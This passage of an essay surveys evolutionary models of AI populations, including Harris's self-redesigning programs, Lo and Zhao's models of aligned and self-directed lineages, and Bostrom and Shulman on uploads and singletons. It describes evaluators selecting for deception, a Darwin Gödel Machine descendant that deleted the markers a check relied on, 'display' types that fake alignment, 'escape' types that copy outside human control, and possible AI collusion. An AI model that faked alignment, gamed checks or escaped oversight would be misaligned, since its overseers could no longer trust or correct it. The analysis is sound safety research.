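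The PNAS paper also asked whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind Covid-19 came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in the wild, while AI systems have always been domesticated. The reply was that he had misread the comparison, which meant only that people knew the routes by which such diseases arise and could have regulated those routes better. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped all the routes before 2020. Neither version of the comparison helps much in estimating the probability of feral AI.

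### Words, facts and remedies

Some of this dispute is about definitions: whether breeding counts as natural selection, whether a chatbot that exploits human weaknesses is selfish, and whether a lie is deception when the system telling it has nothing at stake. The answers affect which theory applies, but they don't change how safe a system is.

Other disagreements are factual. Comparing the market shares of models that differ mainly in docility would help to settle whether docility loses or wins a developer customers. To find out whether cleverer systems are harder to test, researchers could plant known faults in models of different ability and see how many the inspectors find. They could also test, in a closed environment, whether an AI system today can obtain computing power, copy itself, and pass on useful differences, all without help. Boudry's claim that AI remains fully domesticated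 and the authors' claim that it is edging away from domestication both depend on the result.

The two sides also disagree about what to do while the facts are unclear. In their reply, the authors appealed to the precautionary principle, the rule that a serious possible harm can justify action before there is proof. Boudry dislikes the principle because it counts the risks of a technology and ignores the harm of doing without it. He blames it for extra deaths from fossil fuels where countries rejected nuclear power, and for blindness that rice enriched with vitamin A could have prevented. He does accept that irreversible catastrophe may be a special case, so the two sides differ mostly over how probable such a catastrophe is.

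Their practical advice differs less than their arguments do. Müller and his co-authors want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised, absolute and complete, according to a press release from HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network. Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. That is a much smaller demand than central control of all copying, which would be hard to reconcile with publishing a model's weights, since anyone who downloads them can copy them.

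Hendrycks proposes the most remedies, because he thinks the selection pressure already exists and that people have to oppose it at several points. He would give AI systems an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks immoral actions, and use automated tools to look for deception inside them. Their objectives could come from a simulated "moral parliament" in which delegates for different ethical views bargain and vote, so that no single theory dominates. He wants AI regulated the way aviation is, with no legal rights for AI systems for several decades, and he wants nobody to build systems that can suffer. He also wants companies and countries to cooperate closely enough to remove the competitive pressure itself, which follows most directly from his argument and is the hardest of his proposals to carry out.

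He also proposes an "AI Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's Leviathan, in which a coalition of humans and cooperating AI systems would restrain any selfish AI. This is close to Boudry's plan for tame AI systems that hunt feral ones. Hendrycks warns that the AI members might collude against people, and that the coalition would be useless against a single agent stronger than all the rest combined.

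## Mathematical models of selection among AI systems

Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had predicted disaster without building a model. Three papers from 2026 provide part of what he asked for. Kenneth Harris of University College London models programs that write their own successors. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT model AI systems that need people's help to recover from breakdowns, and in a companion paper they ask how fast such systems could adapt. The results are theorems about populations that meet certain assumptions, and nobody has measured whether any real population of AI systems meets them.

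### Programs that write their successors

Boudry and Friederich pointed out that a new AI model can be a wholesale redesign, and Harris builds his model around that difference from biology. Genetic mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, so biologists can picture a population moving over a landscape and settling somewhere. A program that designs its successor may produce something very different from itself, and will almost never return to an earlier design. Harris therefore replaces the landscape with a tree that branches forever. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might write.

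Each program has a fixed probability of writing each possible successor, and people can't change these probabilities. People control fitness, which in this model is the amount of computing they give to a program's descendants. They might base that amount on how well the program does some measurable job, or on their own impression of the program. Either way, this is a breeder scenario, in which people choose among designs they didn't make.

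A program can earn a lot of computing today and still write poor successors. In an invented example, program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 2. After one generation, A's line has three units of computing and B's has one. After three generations, A's line still has three units and B's has four, and after ten, B's has 512 while A's still has three.

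Harris measures this long-run success with what he calls the lineage exponent. Start with one unit of computing at a program, let Z(s) be the total held by its descendants after s generations, and take the s-th root:

lineage exponent = limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows

The exponent is the line's average growth factor per generation over the very long run. Harris calculates it by taking the ordinary average of fitness across the line in each generation, then the geometric mean of those averages over time. A's exponent is 1 and B's is 2, so B's descendants eventually make up almost the whole population, even though A was three times as fit at the start.

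A descendant's exponent can never exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's line includes the descendant's. If it is lower, the descendant's branch may hold plenty of computing for a while, but its share shrinks towards zero. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has fitness 1, its two possible successors have 1.5 and 0.5, and the change in fitness halves with each generation after that. No descendant of the weaker successor can exceed 1, while the other branch contains programs that approach 2.

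### Why fitness need not rise

Fisher's result on average fitness assumes no mutation. With mutation, a population can even abandon the highest peak. Harris illustrates this with a standard biological model in which fitness forms a bell-shaped hill. For two traits, the population's long-run growth factor is the height of the hill multiplied by

2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))

where ν is the square of the typical mutation size divided by the hill's width. Take a hill of height 2 that is only as wide as a typical mutation, so that ν = 1. Its growth factor is 0.76, because most offspring land on the slopes or off the hill. A hill half as high but ten times as wide gives 0.90, so the population on the lower hill wins. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have supported it.

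In a tree of programs that write their own successors, fitness may not rise at all. If each program can write only one successor, there are no alternatives for selection to act on, and fitness can follow any path, including a steady fall to zero. The mathematics allows a clever program to write a worse one, and a temporarily worse design might be a necessary step towards a better one.

Harris then looks for conditions that would make fitness rise. The weaker of his two conditions requires every program to have at least some fixed probability, η, of writing a successor at least as fit as itself. Under this condition, the long-run geometric mean of fitness can't fall below η times the highest reachable fitness, but average fitness can still swing up and down forever.

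The stronger condition, which he calls η-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself. If reachable fitness also has a finite upper limit, average fitness converges to that limit, and almost every program ends up close to it.

To illustrate the proof, suppose the upper limit on fitness is 2 and η is 10%. Locked copies with fitness above 1.9 multiply by more than 1.9 per generation. An unlocked program can have fitness as high as 2, but at least a tenth of its offspring go into locked lines, so it leaves at most 1.8 unlocked offspring. All other locked copies have fitness of 1.9 or less. The highly fit locked copies therefore outgrow the rest, and the same argument works for any other threshold below 2.

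So the theorem needs a reserve of old designs that keep running unchanged. A developer who ran exact copies of every past model alongside the redesigned ones would nearly provide this, but developers usually retire old models. Locked copies also come to make up nearly the whole population, so by the time fitness approaches its maximum, almost all of these self-designing programs have stopped redesigning themselves.

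Without an upper limit on fitness, the guarantee no longer holds. A new program may be so successful that its offspring vastly outnumber all earlier programs, even though most of those offspring are duds. If this keeps happening, a large share of the population can have zero fitness at any given time while the average grows without limit. Harmless duds would only waste computing, but Harris points out that a high average would offer little reassurance if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe.

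### When evaluators reward deception

People want useful systems, but fitness is at best a proxy for usefulness. Harris's result on deception applies when evaluators' scores are the sum of a system's real capability and the credit it gains by deceiving them. Suppose one system earns 6 points for capability and 3 for deception, while an honest rival earns 8 for capability and 0 for deception. If people allocate computing power in proportion to the total score, the deceptive system gets 9 units for every 8 the honest one gets. If the two lines start with equal numbers and successors score the same as their parents, the deceptive line makes up about 76% of the population after ten generations, and people have less capability than they could have had.

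In Harris's model, though, this stage is temporary. He assumes that capability and deception evolve independently, so a program can combine the honest system's 8 for capability with the other's 3 for deception. Under η-locking and bounded fitness, the population converges to the highest reachable value of both. The eventual winner therefore scores 8 + 3, with the greatest reachable capability and the greatest reachable ability to fool the people who assess it.

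The result depends on the two scores being additive and independent. If deception took effort away from capability, the population might settle on some compromise. If evaluators caught deceivers often enough, deception would lower the score and selection would remove it, as in the earlier calculation about hidden offences. Harris shows that if deception raises the score at all and doesn't reduce capability, making systems more capable won't select against it. He neither shows nor claims that evaluators are easy to fool.

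As a remedy, he suggests allocating computing by automated tests of a well-defined task, with no human judgment involved. He accepts that systems might then exploit the tests, but thinks this would at least stop selecting for skill at deceiving people. That benefit is real but may be modest. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-rewriting program that Müller and his colleagues cited, one descendant got a perfect score on a check for invented tool use by deleting the markers that the check relied on. This deceived no one during scoring, but it would have misled anyone who later trusted the score.

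Harris's model leaves out a good deal, most of which he lists himself. His programs don't communicate, form coalitions or respond to what people and other programs do. Lines of descent never merge, though they do in real AI development. People also keep control of the computing throughout, so the model doesn't cover what happens after they lose it.

### Insurance against shared failure

In Harris's model, a program has the same fitness whenever it runs. The fitness of real systems varies over time, and copies of the same model tend to do well or badly together because they share weights, hardware and suppliers. Lo and Zhao argue that this could lead selection to favour systems that help people.

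Lo and Zhao start from an argument about growth that Brennan and Lo published in 2011. Populations compound, so a lineage's size after many generations depends on the product of its growth factors. A lineage that triples nine times and then loses every member is extinct, however high its average growth factor. The right measure is the average logarithm of the growth factor, because a lineage with a higher value will eventually outnumber a rival by any margin. *Alignment by Socialization*, another paper from 2026, applies the same framework to a single agent that has to choose between completing its task and following a rule of conduct, whereas Lo and Zhao deal with two populations.

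In Lo and Zhao's model, an AI instance is a fixed amount of computing, enough to run one copy of a reference model. In each generation, an instance either spends everything it earns on making more copies, which Lo and Zhao call self-directed behaviour, or gives up part of its earnings to provide a service to people, which they call aligned behaviour. Aligned behaviour does not require the instance to care about anyone. A lineage's inherited trait is the probability, f, that its instances take the aligned action, so instances in a lineage with f = 0.6 help people 60% of the time.

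Now and then a shared failure hits every instance at once. People then restore some of them, and prefer those that have been helpful.

In an illustrative example, each generation is normal with probability 0.8 and has a failure with probability 0.2. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves 3 copies and an aligned one leaves 2. After a failure, people restore one copy of each aligned instance and none of the self-directed ones. The size of a lineage with aligned share f is therefore multiplied by 3 − f in a normal generation and by f in one with a failure.

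| Aligned share f | Growth in a normal generation | Growth after a failure | Average growth factor | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 2.40 | extinct at first failure |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 2.34 | 1.48 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.22 | 1.74 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.04 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.80 | 1.74 |

The completely self-directed lineage has the highest average growth but dies out at the first failure. The best share f devoted to helping people maximises the expected logarithm of growth, 0.8 ln(3 − f) + 0.2 ln f. Its slope is zero when 0.8/(3 − f) = 0.2/f, which gives f = 0.6. Over ten generations with two failures, one instance with this policy grows to about 396 copies, while a fully aligned one grows to 256. Like insurance, helping people reduces growth in good times but keeps the lineage from dying out in bad ones.

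Lo and Zhao's general formula gives the same answer. When people choose perfectly, offer no rewards in normal times and are the only source of repair, the best share is the probability of failure divided by the fraction of normal output lost to alignment, capped at 1. Here that is 0.2 divided by 1/3, or 0.6. If failures are rare and helping greatly reduces output, this kind of insurance supports very little helpfulness.

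It also depends on people recognising who helped them. Suppose people restore a fraction e of the self-directed instances by mistake. The best share becomes 0.6 − 0.8e/(1 − e), or zero if that is negative. This share falls to 0.4 when e is 20% and reaches zero when e is 3/7, or about 43%. At 50% it is still zero, because self-directed instances get half the protection without helping anyone.

In Lo and Zhao's version, people also mistakenly fail to restore some of the aligned instances, at the same error rate. With the numbers above, people must restore more than 70% of aligned instances and fewer than 30% of self-directed ones. This is the same condition, since only the ratio matters and 30/70 is 3/7.

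The most doubtful assumption seems to be that instances of a lineage choose independently. Copies of one model tend to do similar things in similar situations, and a lineage can't reduce its risk by mixing behaviours if all its members act alike. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao analyse the opposite extreme, in which every instance takes the same action in each generation. Selection then favours either full alignment or none. In the example, alignment disappears when people mistakenly restore just under 20% of self-directed instances, compared with 43% when instances act independently.

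People also seem unlikely to restore instances one at a time according to their past conduct. After an outage, a company would more likely restart a whole model or switch to a competitor's. A model's overall record could still affect that decision, so the insurance idea might still apply, but the thresholds would be different.

People already reward helpful systems by paying for them, and the model allows for such rewards. If well-targeted rewards in normal times offset the disadvantage of helping, selection favours full alignment even without disasters. In the example, the reward would need to be one extra copy per generation for each aligned instance. But Lo and Zhao set such rewards to zero in most of their later results, which makes those results more pessimistic.

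### How the incentive wears away

The dependence that Butler relied on may not last, and selection can itself help to end it.

If instances can partly recover from failures without help, each leaves h copies in addition to those people restore. When people choose perfectly, the best share in the example becomes 0.6 − 0.8h, which reaches zero when h is 0.75. Alignment therefore disappears while self-repair is still weaker than human help. When failures are rarer, much less self-repair is enough to eliminate alignment. In a case Lo and Zhao give, with a 2% chance of failure and a 10% cost of alignment, selection favours no alignment once self-repair reaches about a fifth of what people provide.

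A lineage might also pay for its own backups. In the example, an aligned instance gives up a third of its normal output to gain one copy after a failure. If the same third spent on private backups would save more than one copy, selection drops alignment entirely. The best lineage still spends a fifth of its output on protection, exactly as it did before, but none of that spending now benefits people. (The switch is this sudden because Lo and Zhao assume that each extra unit spent on backups buys the same protection. With diminishing returns, some lineages would probably do best with both kinds of insurance.)

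Growth alone can have the same effect. If people have a fixed total capacity for repairs, each instance gets less of it as the number of AIs rises, and helping people becomes less worthwhile. Alignment then disappears permanently if self-directed instances can keep growing in number without human help. In the example, they can do so by saving slightly more than one instance in 81 after each failure, because their numbers grow 81-fold by tripling in the other four generations out of five. If the population can barely grow without people, failures keep reducing it, and alignment can return.

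People may also stop checking which AI systems deserve help. Checking takes effort, but everyone can benefit from the better behaviour it produces, including people who did no checking. Lo and Zhao model checking as an inherited trait. If everyone benefits equally, people who don't check have more descendants, and those who do check disappear. If people who check keep enough of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but only when enough people already do it, because a few people can't change how AI systems behave.

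The free-rider problem is familiar and real, but the part about inheritance is much less convincing. Human generations last 25 to 30 years, while the model counts between 25 and 120 AI generations in the same period. People also usually organise inspections by levying taxes and hiring inspectors, which doesn't require those who support inspection to have more children than those who don't. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real institutions are more complicated than their two types of human. This part of the model is best read as a reason for paying for evaluation collectively, since its benefits are shared.

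### Whether the favoured alignment is enough

Even when selection favours some helpfulness, people may need more of it than selection provides. Lo and Zhao add an equation for human population growth in which aligned activity helps people, self-directed activity harms them, and both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant relative to humans. If these effects can grow without limit, the aligned share that people need is

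harm / (harm + benefit)

where each term is the effect of one unit of activity. If a unit of self-directed activity does as much harm as a unit of aligned activity does good, people need a share of at least 0.5. If it does twice as much harm, they need two thirds.

If each instance in the example leaves 0.05 copies after a failure without help, selection favours an aligned share of 0.56. That share is enough to sustain the human population in the first case but not in the second, where humans die out even though AI systems help them more than half the time. AI systems that could never recover without people would be safer in this respect. If the capacity to repair them falls with human numbers, the AI population collapses before it can drive humans to extinction, although it may do a great deal of damage first.

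When human repair capacity grows with the human population, chance also affects the outcome. Lo and Zhao simulated pairs of histories that differed only in when failures struck. In one history, five failures in the first human generation held back AI numbers while the human population grew and could offer more help, and people did well. In another, there was only one early failure, AI numbers rose too quickly, and the human population declined towards zero. Alignment reached the required level within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 simulated histories.

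These extinction results depend heavily on the assumption that self-directed activity reduces human population growth, which Lo and Zhao don't derive from how AI systems would use land, energy or money. An AI system that spends all its income on copying itself might crowd people out, or it might only cause them expense and inconvenience. If the harm is small enough compared with the ordinary rate of human population growth, and AI's influence has an upper limit, the required share is zero.

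Lo and Zhao also sampled 400,000 combinations of parameters from ranges they chose for illustration. Without rewards in normal times, selection favoured some alignment in 7.9% of the combinations, and enough for human survival in 2.4%. Adding a reward worth 20% of normal output raised the second figure to 36.4%. Using more favourable ranges for failure rates, costs, accuracy and the required share all at once raised it to 99.7%, even without rewards. They warn that none of these figures is the probability of a real outcome. The results depend heavily on quantities nobody knows, especially how often a failure would wipe out every unrestored instance.

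### Penalties that select for appearances

At present, people can refuse to deploy or fund systems they dislike without waiting for them to fail. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty on copying, in which an instance that evaluators judge to be self-directed loses a fraction of its copies. The model now has four inherited types. Self-directed instances behave as before, and compliant ones actually help people. Display types use resources to look aligned without being so, and escape types use resources to copy themselves through channels that people don't control.

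In Lo and Zhao's own example, real compliance reduces output by 10%, display by 15% and escape by 20%. Evaluators misjudge one instance in ten. The table gives each type's growth as a fraction of normal growth.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape | Type that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
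| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Display |

Compliance wins only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A weak penalty doesn't offset the disadvantage of complying. A very strong one also hurts the compliant type, because evaluators sometimes punish it by mistake, while the display type never gets caught.

The upper limit exists because evaluators punish some innocent systems, while display and escape are never punished in the model, so it doesn't mean that lenient regulation is best. If evaluators misjudged one instance in twenty instead of one in ten, compliance would beat both alternatives even at the maximum penalty. But if pretending were less burdensome than complying, no penalty would favour compliance. The relative burden of complying and pretending therefore needs to be measured, and it is largely unknown for current AI systems.

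Control may also produce good behaviour that fades once control ends. Suppose people stop penalising systems, restore them regardless of conduct and offer no other rewards. If alignment lowers fitness by 5% per AI generation and there are 50 AI generations in a human one, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems falls to about 8% of its starting value within one human generation. The decline can be much slower if people still take some care over which systems they restore. In three simulated cases, the average aligned share stayed at or above 0.87 during the first human generation after control ended, although it was heading towards 0.48, 0.38 and 0.20. The median time to get close to those values was between 12 and 45 human generations. Someone who checked after 25 years might therefore reasonably but wrongly conclude that alignment was stable.

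Lo and Zhao, like Harris, leave intentions out of their model. It therefore excludes a system that works out what the evaluators are looking for and plans around them, a limitation Lo and Zhao acknowledge.

### How fast each kind of evolution adapts

The companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), compares how quickly a population adjusts to a changed environment under three kinds of evolution. Under Darwinian evolution, inherited behaviour is fixed, so the population adapts only as lineages whose behaviour already suits the new environment outgrow the others. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn and pass on what they have learned, as AI systems might pass on their updated weights. Under agent-directed evolution, individuals first try out several variants of themselves and keep the best one, then learn and pass on the result.

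The environment in this model has two states, and each of two actions succeeds in only one of them. An individual that picks the wrong action leaves no copies, so a lineage that always chose the action that succeeds in the likelier state would die out the first time the other state occurred. A lineage grows fastest if it takes each action as often as that action would succeed. Lo and Zhao measure poor adaptation by the growth a population loses when its behaviour differs from this optimum.

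In the main example, the best frequency for one action shifts from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new way. Learning closes a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation, and each trial variant closes a random fraction of it, up to half. The table gives the average number of generations needed to cut the lost growth to a given percentage of its starting value.

| Lost growth remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, one variant | Agent-directed, ten variants |
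|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Most of the Darwinian delay comes from waiting for a very rare lineage to become common. Getting to 10% takes 125 generations, and the next tenfold improvement takes only 20 more. If no individual had the right behaviour at the start, the Darwinian population would never adapt, because the model has no mutation. The other two mechanisms don't need a well-adapted individual at the start. Trying more variants always helps, but ten are not much better than one when each can close only half the gap.

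Lo and Zhao prove the ranking only for cases where learning is effective enough, which in this example means closing more than 7.8% of the gap per generation. The assumed 10% is only slightly above that. They also assume that every variant is an improvement and that only the size of the improvement is random. Real redesigns often make things worse, as Harris's tree allows, so the figure of 6.2 generations shows what a very reliable search could achieve and is little guide to how quickly an actual AI system would improve.

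Fast search is dangerous if the evaluator has the wrong target. Suppose the best frequency is 60% but the evaluator rates 70% highest. The searching lineage moves toward 70% as fast as it would have moved toward 60%, and testing more variants gets it there sooner. The evaluator's records show steady progress. Meanwhile, any lineage that stays at 60% grows about 2.3% faster per generation and will eventually take over. If it starts at one in 10,000, it would need roughly 400 generations to draw level.

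Lo and Zhao describe this slow takeover as natural selection correcting the evaluator's mistake. This is true only in the sense that the correct behaviour in their model is whatever makes a lineage grow fastest. If people wanted something else, such as an agent that stops when told to, the evaluator's target might be the right one, and the same mathematics would describe selection slowly undoing it.

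Even in the agent-directed version, the agent chooses only how many variants to try, and someone else decides which variant is best. None of these models includes an agent that knows it is under selection and acts on its own view of what its descendants should be like.

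## Whether machines with goals could halt their own evolution

An agent with settled goals has a reason to care what its descendants want. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, should refuse to leave successors that prefer checkers, even if those successors would spread faster. An agent that understands selection and cares about something other than leaving copies therefore has a reason to act against it, which strands of RNA and the programs in Harris's model can't do.

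Most people don't try to have as many children as they can. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, points out that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate all the sperm he could to sperm banks, and few men do. But one person's choice to have fewer children doesn't stop selection. If technology and society stayed as they are, Bostrom thinks people would probably evolve a direct wish for offspring or a strong dislike of contraception, since people with those traits would leave more descendants. To halt evolution, an agent has to control what its descendants do, and probably what its rivals do.

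### What competition might remove

Bostrom's paper is mainly about uploads, which are human minds run as software after a detailed brain scan. Nobody has made one. An upload could copy itself almost instantly and the copy would need no childhood, so the population might double within days. Economic growth could not keep up, and average income would fall until agents could barely pay for their existence. Small differences in efficiency would then determine which agents survived.

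He describes two ways this could go wrong. In one, uploads begin to outsource parts of their own minds. An upload that can rent an arithmetic module doesn't need to know arithmetic, and the same goes for language and eventually for decisions about its own life. Uploads that insist on keeping whole minds lose business to those that don't. The process might end in a very rich society made up of networks of modules that are cleverer than any person, but with nobody conscious to benefit from the wealth.

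In the other scenario, the agents stay conscious but do nothing except work. People enjoy humour, art, friendship and sport because these tastes helped their ancestors, or at least did them little harm. In a future economy, agents that do only dull, repetitive work might leave more copies of themselves than agents with such tastes.

Bostrom doesn't mind machines replacing biological humans, provided the machines are conscious and their lives go well. He doesn't predict either outcome. He wants to weaken the belief that evolution will keep producing better things because it has so far.

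Bostrom has several doubts about the hope that play and wit would survive as display. A peacock's tail is a handicap that only a fit bird can bear, so peahens can trust it as a sign of quality, and a joke or a poem may work the same way. But much display in nature is for attracting mates, which software doesn't need. An auditor could also inspect an agent directly, much as a bank now checks an applicant's statements rather than their watch. And some displays have little value in themselves. Chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, competed by destroying great quantities of their own wealth.

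Bostrom uses "eudaemonic" for agents that keep their consciousness and their pastimes. Like the restrained agents in the earlier example with unlimited room, they could keep the same numbers while others take nearly all the unclaimed resources. He counts this as a disaster even though the eudaemonic agents survive, because those resources could have supported worthwhile lives.

### Whether consciousness is a burden

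The argument holds only if consciousness and leisure are competitive disadvantages. Scott Alexander expresses a similar worry in his essay *Meditations on Moloch*. In December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge identified the assumption behind that worry in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*. The assumption is that human values are somehow bad at spreading, so competition removes them.

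Nobody knows whether consciousness would help machines compete. It evolved in animals, so it was presumably either useful to them or a by-product of something useful. Bostrom replies that brains have constraints that software doesn't. Neurons can't send large amounts of data to another brain, and no animal can buy a copy of another's language ability. Without those limits, the most efficient design may look nothing like a human mind. He also admits that a mathematics module might work well only with a language module built to fit it, and that both might work well only with a matching decision-maker. In that case, complete minds organized roughly like ours would keep their advantage, but that wouldn't establish that they were conscious.

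If consciousness has no effect on behaviour, selection can't act on it, and a redesign might accidentally remove it without any customer or rival noticing.

Even a slight reproductive disadvantage would matter. Suppose conscious agents start as half of the population and leave 1% fewer copies per generation than unconscious ones. Their share would fall to 1% after about 457 generations, or 15 months at one generation a day.

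The case about leisure is stronger because the mechanism is clearer. Human workers get tired, so an employer gains something by letting them rest. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how emulations (software copies of human brains) could avoid this. An operator saves an emulation's state when it is most alert, starts a copy from that state for each short job, and deletes the copy when the job is done. The emulation would need to rest only once, before its state is saved. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times over. The copies would have no leisure, but they might feel well throughout their short lives, so their work need not be the misery that the word "drudgery" suggests.

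### Copying without change

If every copy is identical to its original, selection has no new variants to act on. If each copy has a probability *u* of changing, the share of lines still unchanged after *n* generations is (1 − *u*)ⁿ.

| Chance of change per copy | Lines unchanged after 100 generations | After 10,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | practically none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 37% |
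| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 99% |

Computers can do much more than animals to lower their mutation rate. If a machine stores three copies of a file and takes the majority version, an error gets through only if two of the three copies go wrong. With independent errors at one in a million, the chance of that is about three in a trillion. Bostrom adds that engineers could encrypt a replicator's control system so that almost any random change wrecks it, in which case a copying error produces a copy that doesn't work instead of a new variety.

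This protection is more necessary in large populations. A million lines copied for 100 generations involve 100 million copyings, and at one error per million copyings, about 100 go wrong. Most of the altered copies would do no better than the originals. But one that left 10% more copies per generation could, if chance didn't eliminate it early, grow from one in a million to half the population in about 145 generations. The three-copy check reduces the expected number of errors over the 100 generations from 100 to 0.0003.

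Random errors are only one source of change, however. Bostrom notes that agents also learn, pick up new ideas, add abilities and combine modules in ways that have unforeseen effects. Preventing all of this would require a static society, which he regards as undesirable in itself. Such a society would also be vulnerable to rivals that kept improving, since Harris's result on η-locking holds only when fitness has an upper limit. Exact copying also wouldn't help if the starting population already included agents that want to multiply whatever the consequences. Some people would gladly make thousands of uploads of themselves, and exact copying would preserve that wish.

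An agent would therefore want to fix its goals and let its abilities change. This would be easy if the goals were in a separate file, because the agent could keep many copies of the file and upgrade everything else. Today's language models have no such file, because training shapes their knowledge and tendencies in the same weights. An agent built this way that redesigned itself would have to check whether the new version still had the same goals. If each redesign had a 1% chance of changing the goals unnoticed, the first row of the table would apply, even if copying between redesigns were perfect.

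Bostrom suggests safety pacts, in which an upload gives trusted overseers the power to reverse a change it is about to make to itself if they judge that the earlier version would have disapproved. An overseer could be a copy of the upload made before the change. This is a reasonable precaution for small changes, but after a large one the overseer may be much less capable than the agent it has to judge. Müller and his colleagues see the same difficulty for human breeders. An agent whose goals had changed would also have a motive to hide it.

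### Copies that act as one body

Preserving a goal is easier when many agents share it and are willing to die for it. Shulman uses the word "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Members could agree to be deleted after a short period of work and replaced by fresh copies of the same saved state. No member would then live long enough for experience to change its loyalties.

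Shulman argues that some people already hold views that would let them accept deletion on this scale. A 2009 survey asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought, or leaned towards thinking, that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept it as a soldier accepts death in war, knowing that other copies will carry on their projects.

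Competition would help such groups to spread. The economist Robin Hanson has argued since the 1990s that people would keep making emulations as long as one could earn more than its computer costs to rent. The extra workers would push wages down, and their demand for computers would push rents up, until the two met. With every worker at subsistence, even a modest gain in productivity would let one lineage price the others out. Superorganisms would have several ways to make such gains. They could run short-lived copies at peak alertness, or try thousands of training methods on copies of one worker and keep only the best result. They could also limit how many copies they made of an improved worker, to keep its wage from falling back down.

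Superorganisms would also be formidable in war. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other with a first strike but certain to lose 90% of its own members in retaliation. Individuals who care about themselves would be horrified at those odds, but a superorganism could replace the lost members as soon as it had built new hardware.

Selection could therefore produce groups that suppress selection among their own members, much as a healthy body keeps its cells from competing. But the groups would still compete with each other, and a group could gain an advantage over the others by changing its shared goals.

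Hanson answered in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He notes that animals and human organisations share values more closely on small scales than on large ones; a firm, for example, is more united than a nation. He infers that shared values become harder to maintain as a group grows, because its parts adapt to different circumstances and someone has to find and remove the resulting differences. Resetting everyone to a single saved version avoids this but sacrifices innovation. The version that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist, and merging what the specialists learned into one mind may be impossible.

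Hanson also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade would capture most of the gains. An emulation could agree, before its creation, to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for itself. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop other lineages from robbing or enslaving them, and extending those rights to copies of the same mind would add little expense. Hanson accepts that teams of copies would find it somewhat easier to coordinate, but he sees no reason why those teams should grow to include a whole civilisation.

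The historical pattern is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests, because no firm or nation could restore its members from a saved state. His point about innovation is stronger. Resets prevent drift by discarding what each copy has learned, so a superorganism can have both stable values and fast learning only if it can separate its copies' values from what they learn. A single agent faces the same problem when it redesigns itself.

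### Ending the competition

Bostrom concludes that evolution could be controlled only by a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level, able to prevent or settle competition there. A power without global control might tax the hiring of mindless modules and subsidise conscious agents within its own territory. But if this slowed its growth, selection would favour faster-growing powers over it. Suppose two powers start at the same size, and one grows by 10% a year while the other spends more on its citizens' enjoyment and grows by 8%. After a century the first is about six times as large. The second might foresee this and give up its policy long before anyone forced it to.

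He does not think free markets would solve the problem. The more productive agents might rob the others, or lobby for laws that transfer the others' wealth to them. The tastes of eudaemonic agents might also drift over time. And the survival of eudaemonic agents is a public good. A million people may all want it, but each spends their money on something else because one person's contribution would hardly matter.

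Requiring a singleton is less restrictive than it seems, because almost any arrangement that reliably ended competition would count as one. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an overwhelmingly powerful machine, a stable alliance of leading powers and a self-enforcing moral code. He also describes how war could lead to the same result, with coalitions bargaining for supporters and advanced agents able to bind themselves permanently to an alliance. Some eudaemonic agents would end up on the winning side with their safety guaranteed, but he regards this route as wasteful.

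Shulman suggests how powers that distrust each other might reach a settlement without fighting. Each contributes copies of its own trusted members to joint inspection teams, which test everyone for breaches of the treaty. Any team member can raise the alarm independently. Messages to the outside are short and public so they can't carry hidden codes, and operators regularly return the inspectors to their saved states so they can't take home secrets about the country they inspect. Both sides have to trust the hardware and software that run the team, but not each other's inspectors.

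In their 2022 work on lock-in, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman argued that institutions built on advanced AI could be extremely stable. Digital storage could hold a detailed record of complex values, error correction could keep it accurate, and copies in many places would protect it from local disasters. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate intelligent action could interrupt such an institution. Deliberate action is a large exception, because the agents inside the institution are intelligent and may come to want something else. Even if the founders' record stayed accurate, someone would still have to interpret it and act on it.

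Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. If that remains true, the first very capable systems will come from a handful of lineages. A few competitors can reach an agreement more easily than millions can, but they could quickly lose this advantage if someone released agents that copied themselves freely.

### Patience and the race into space

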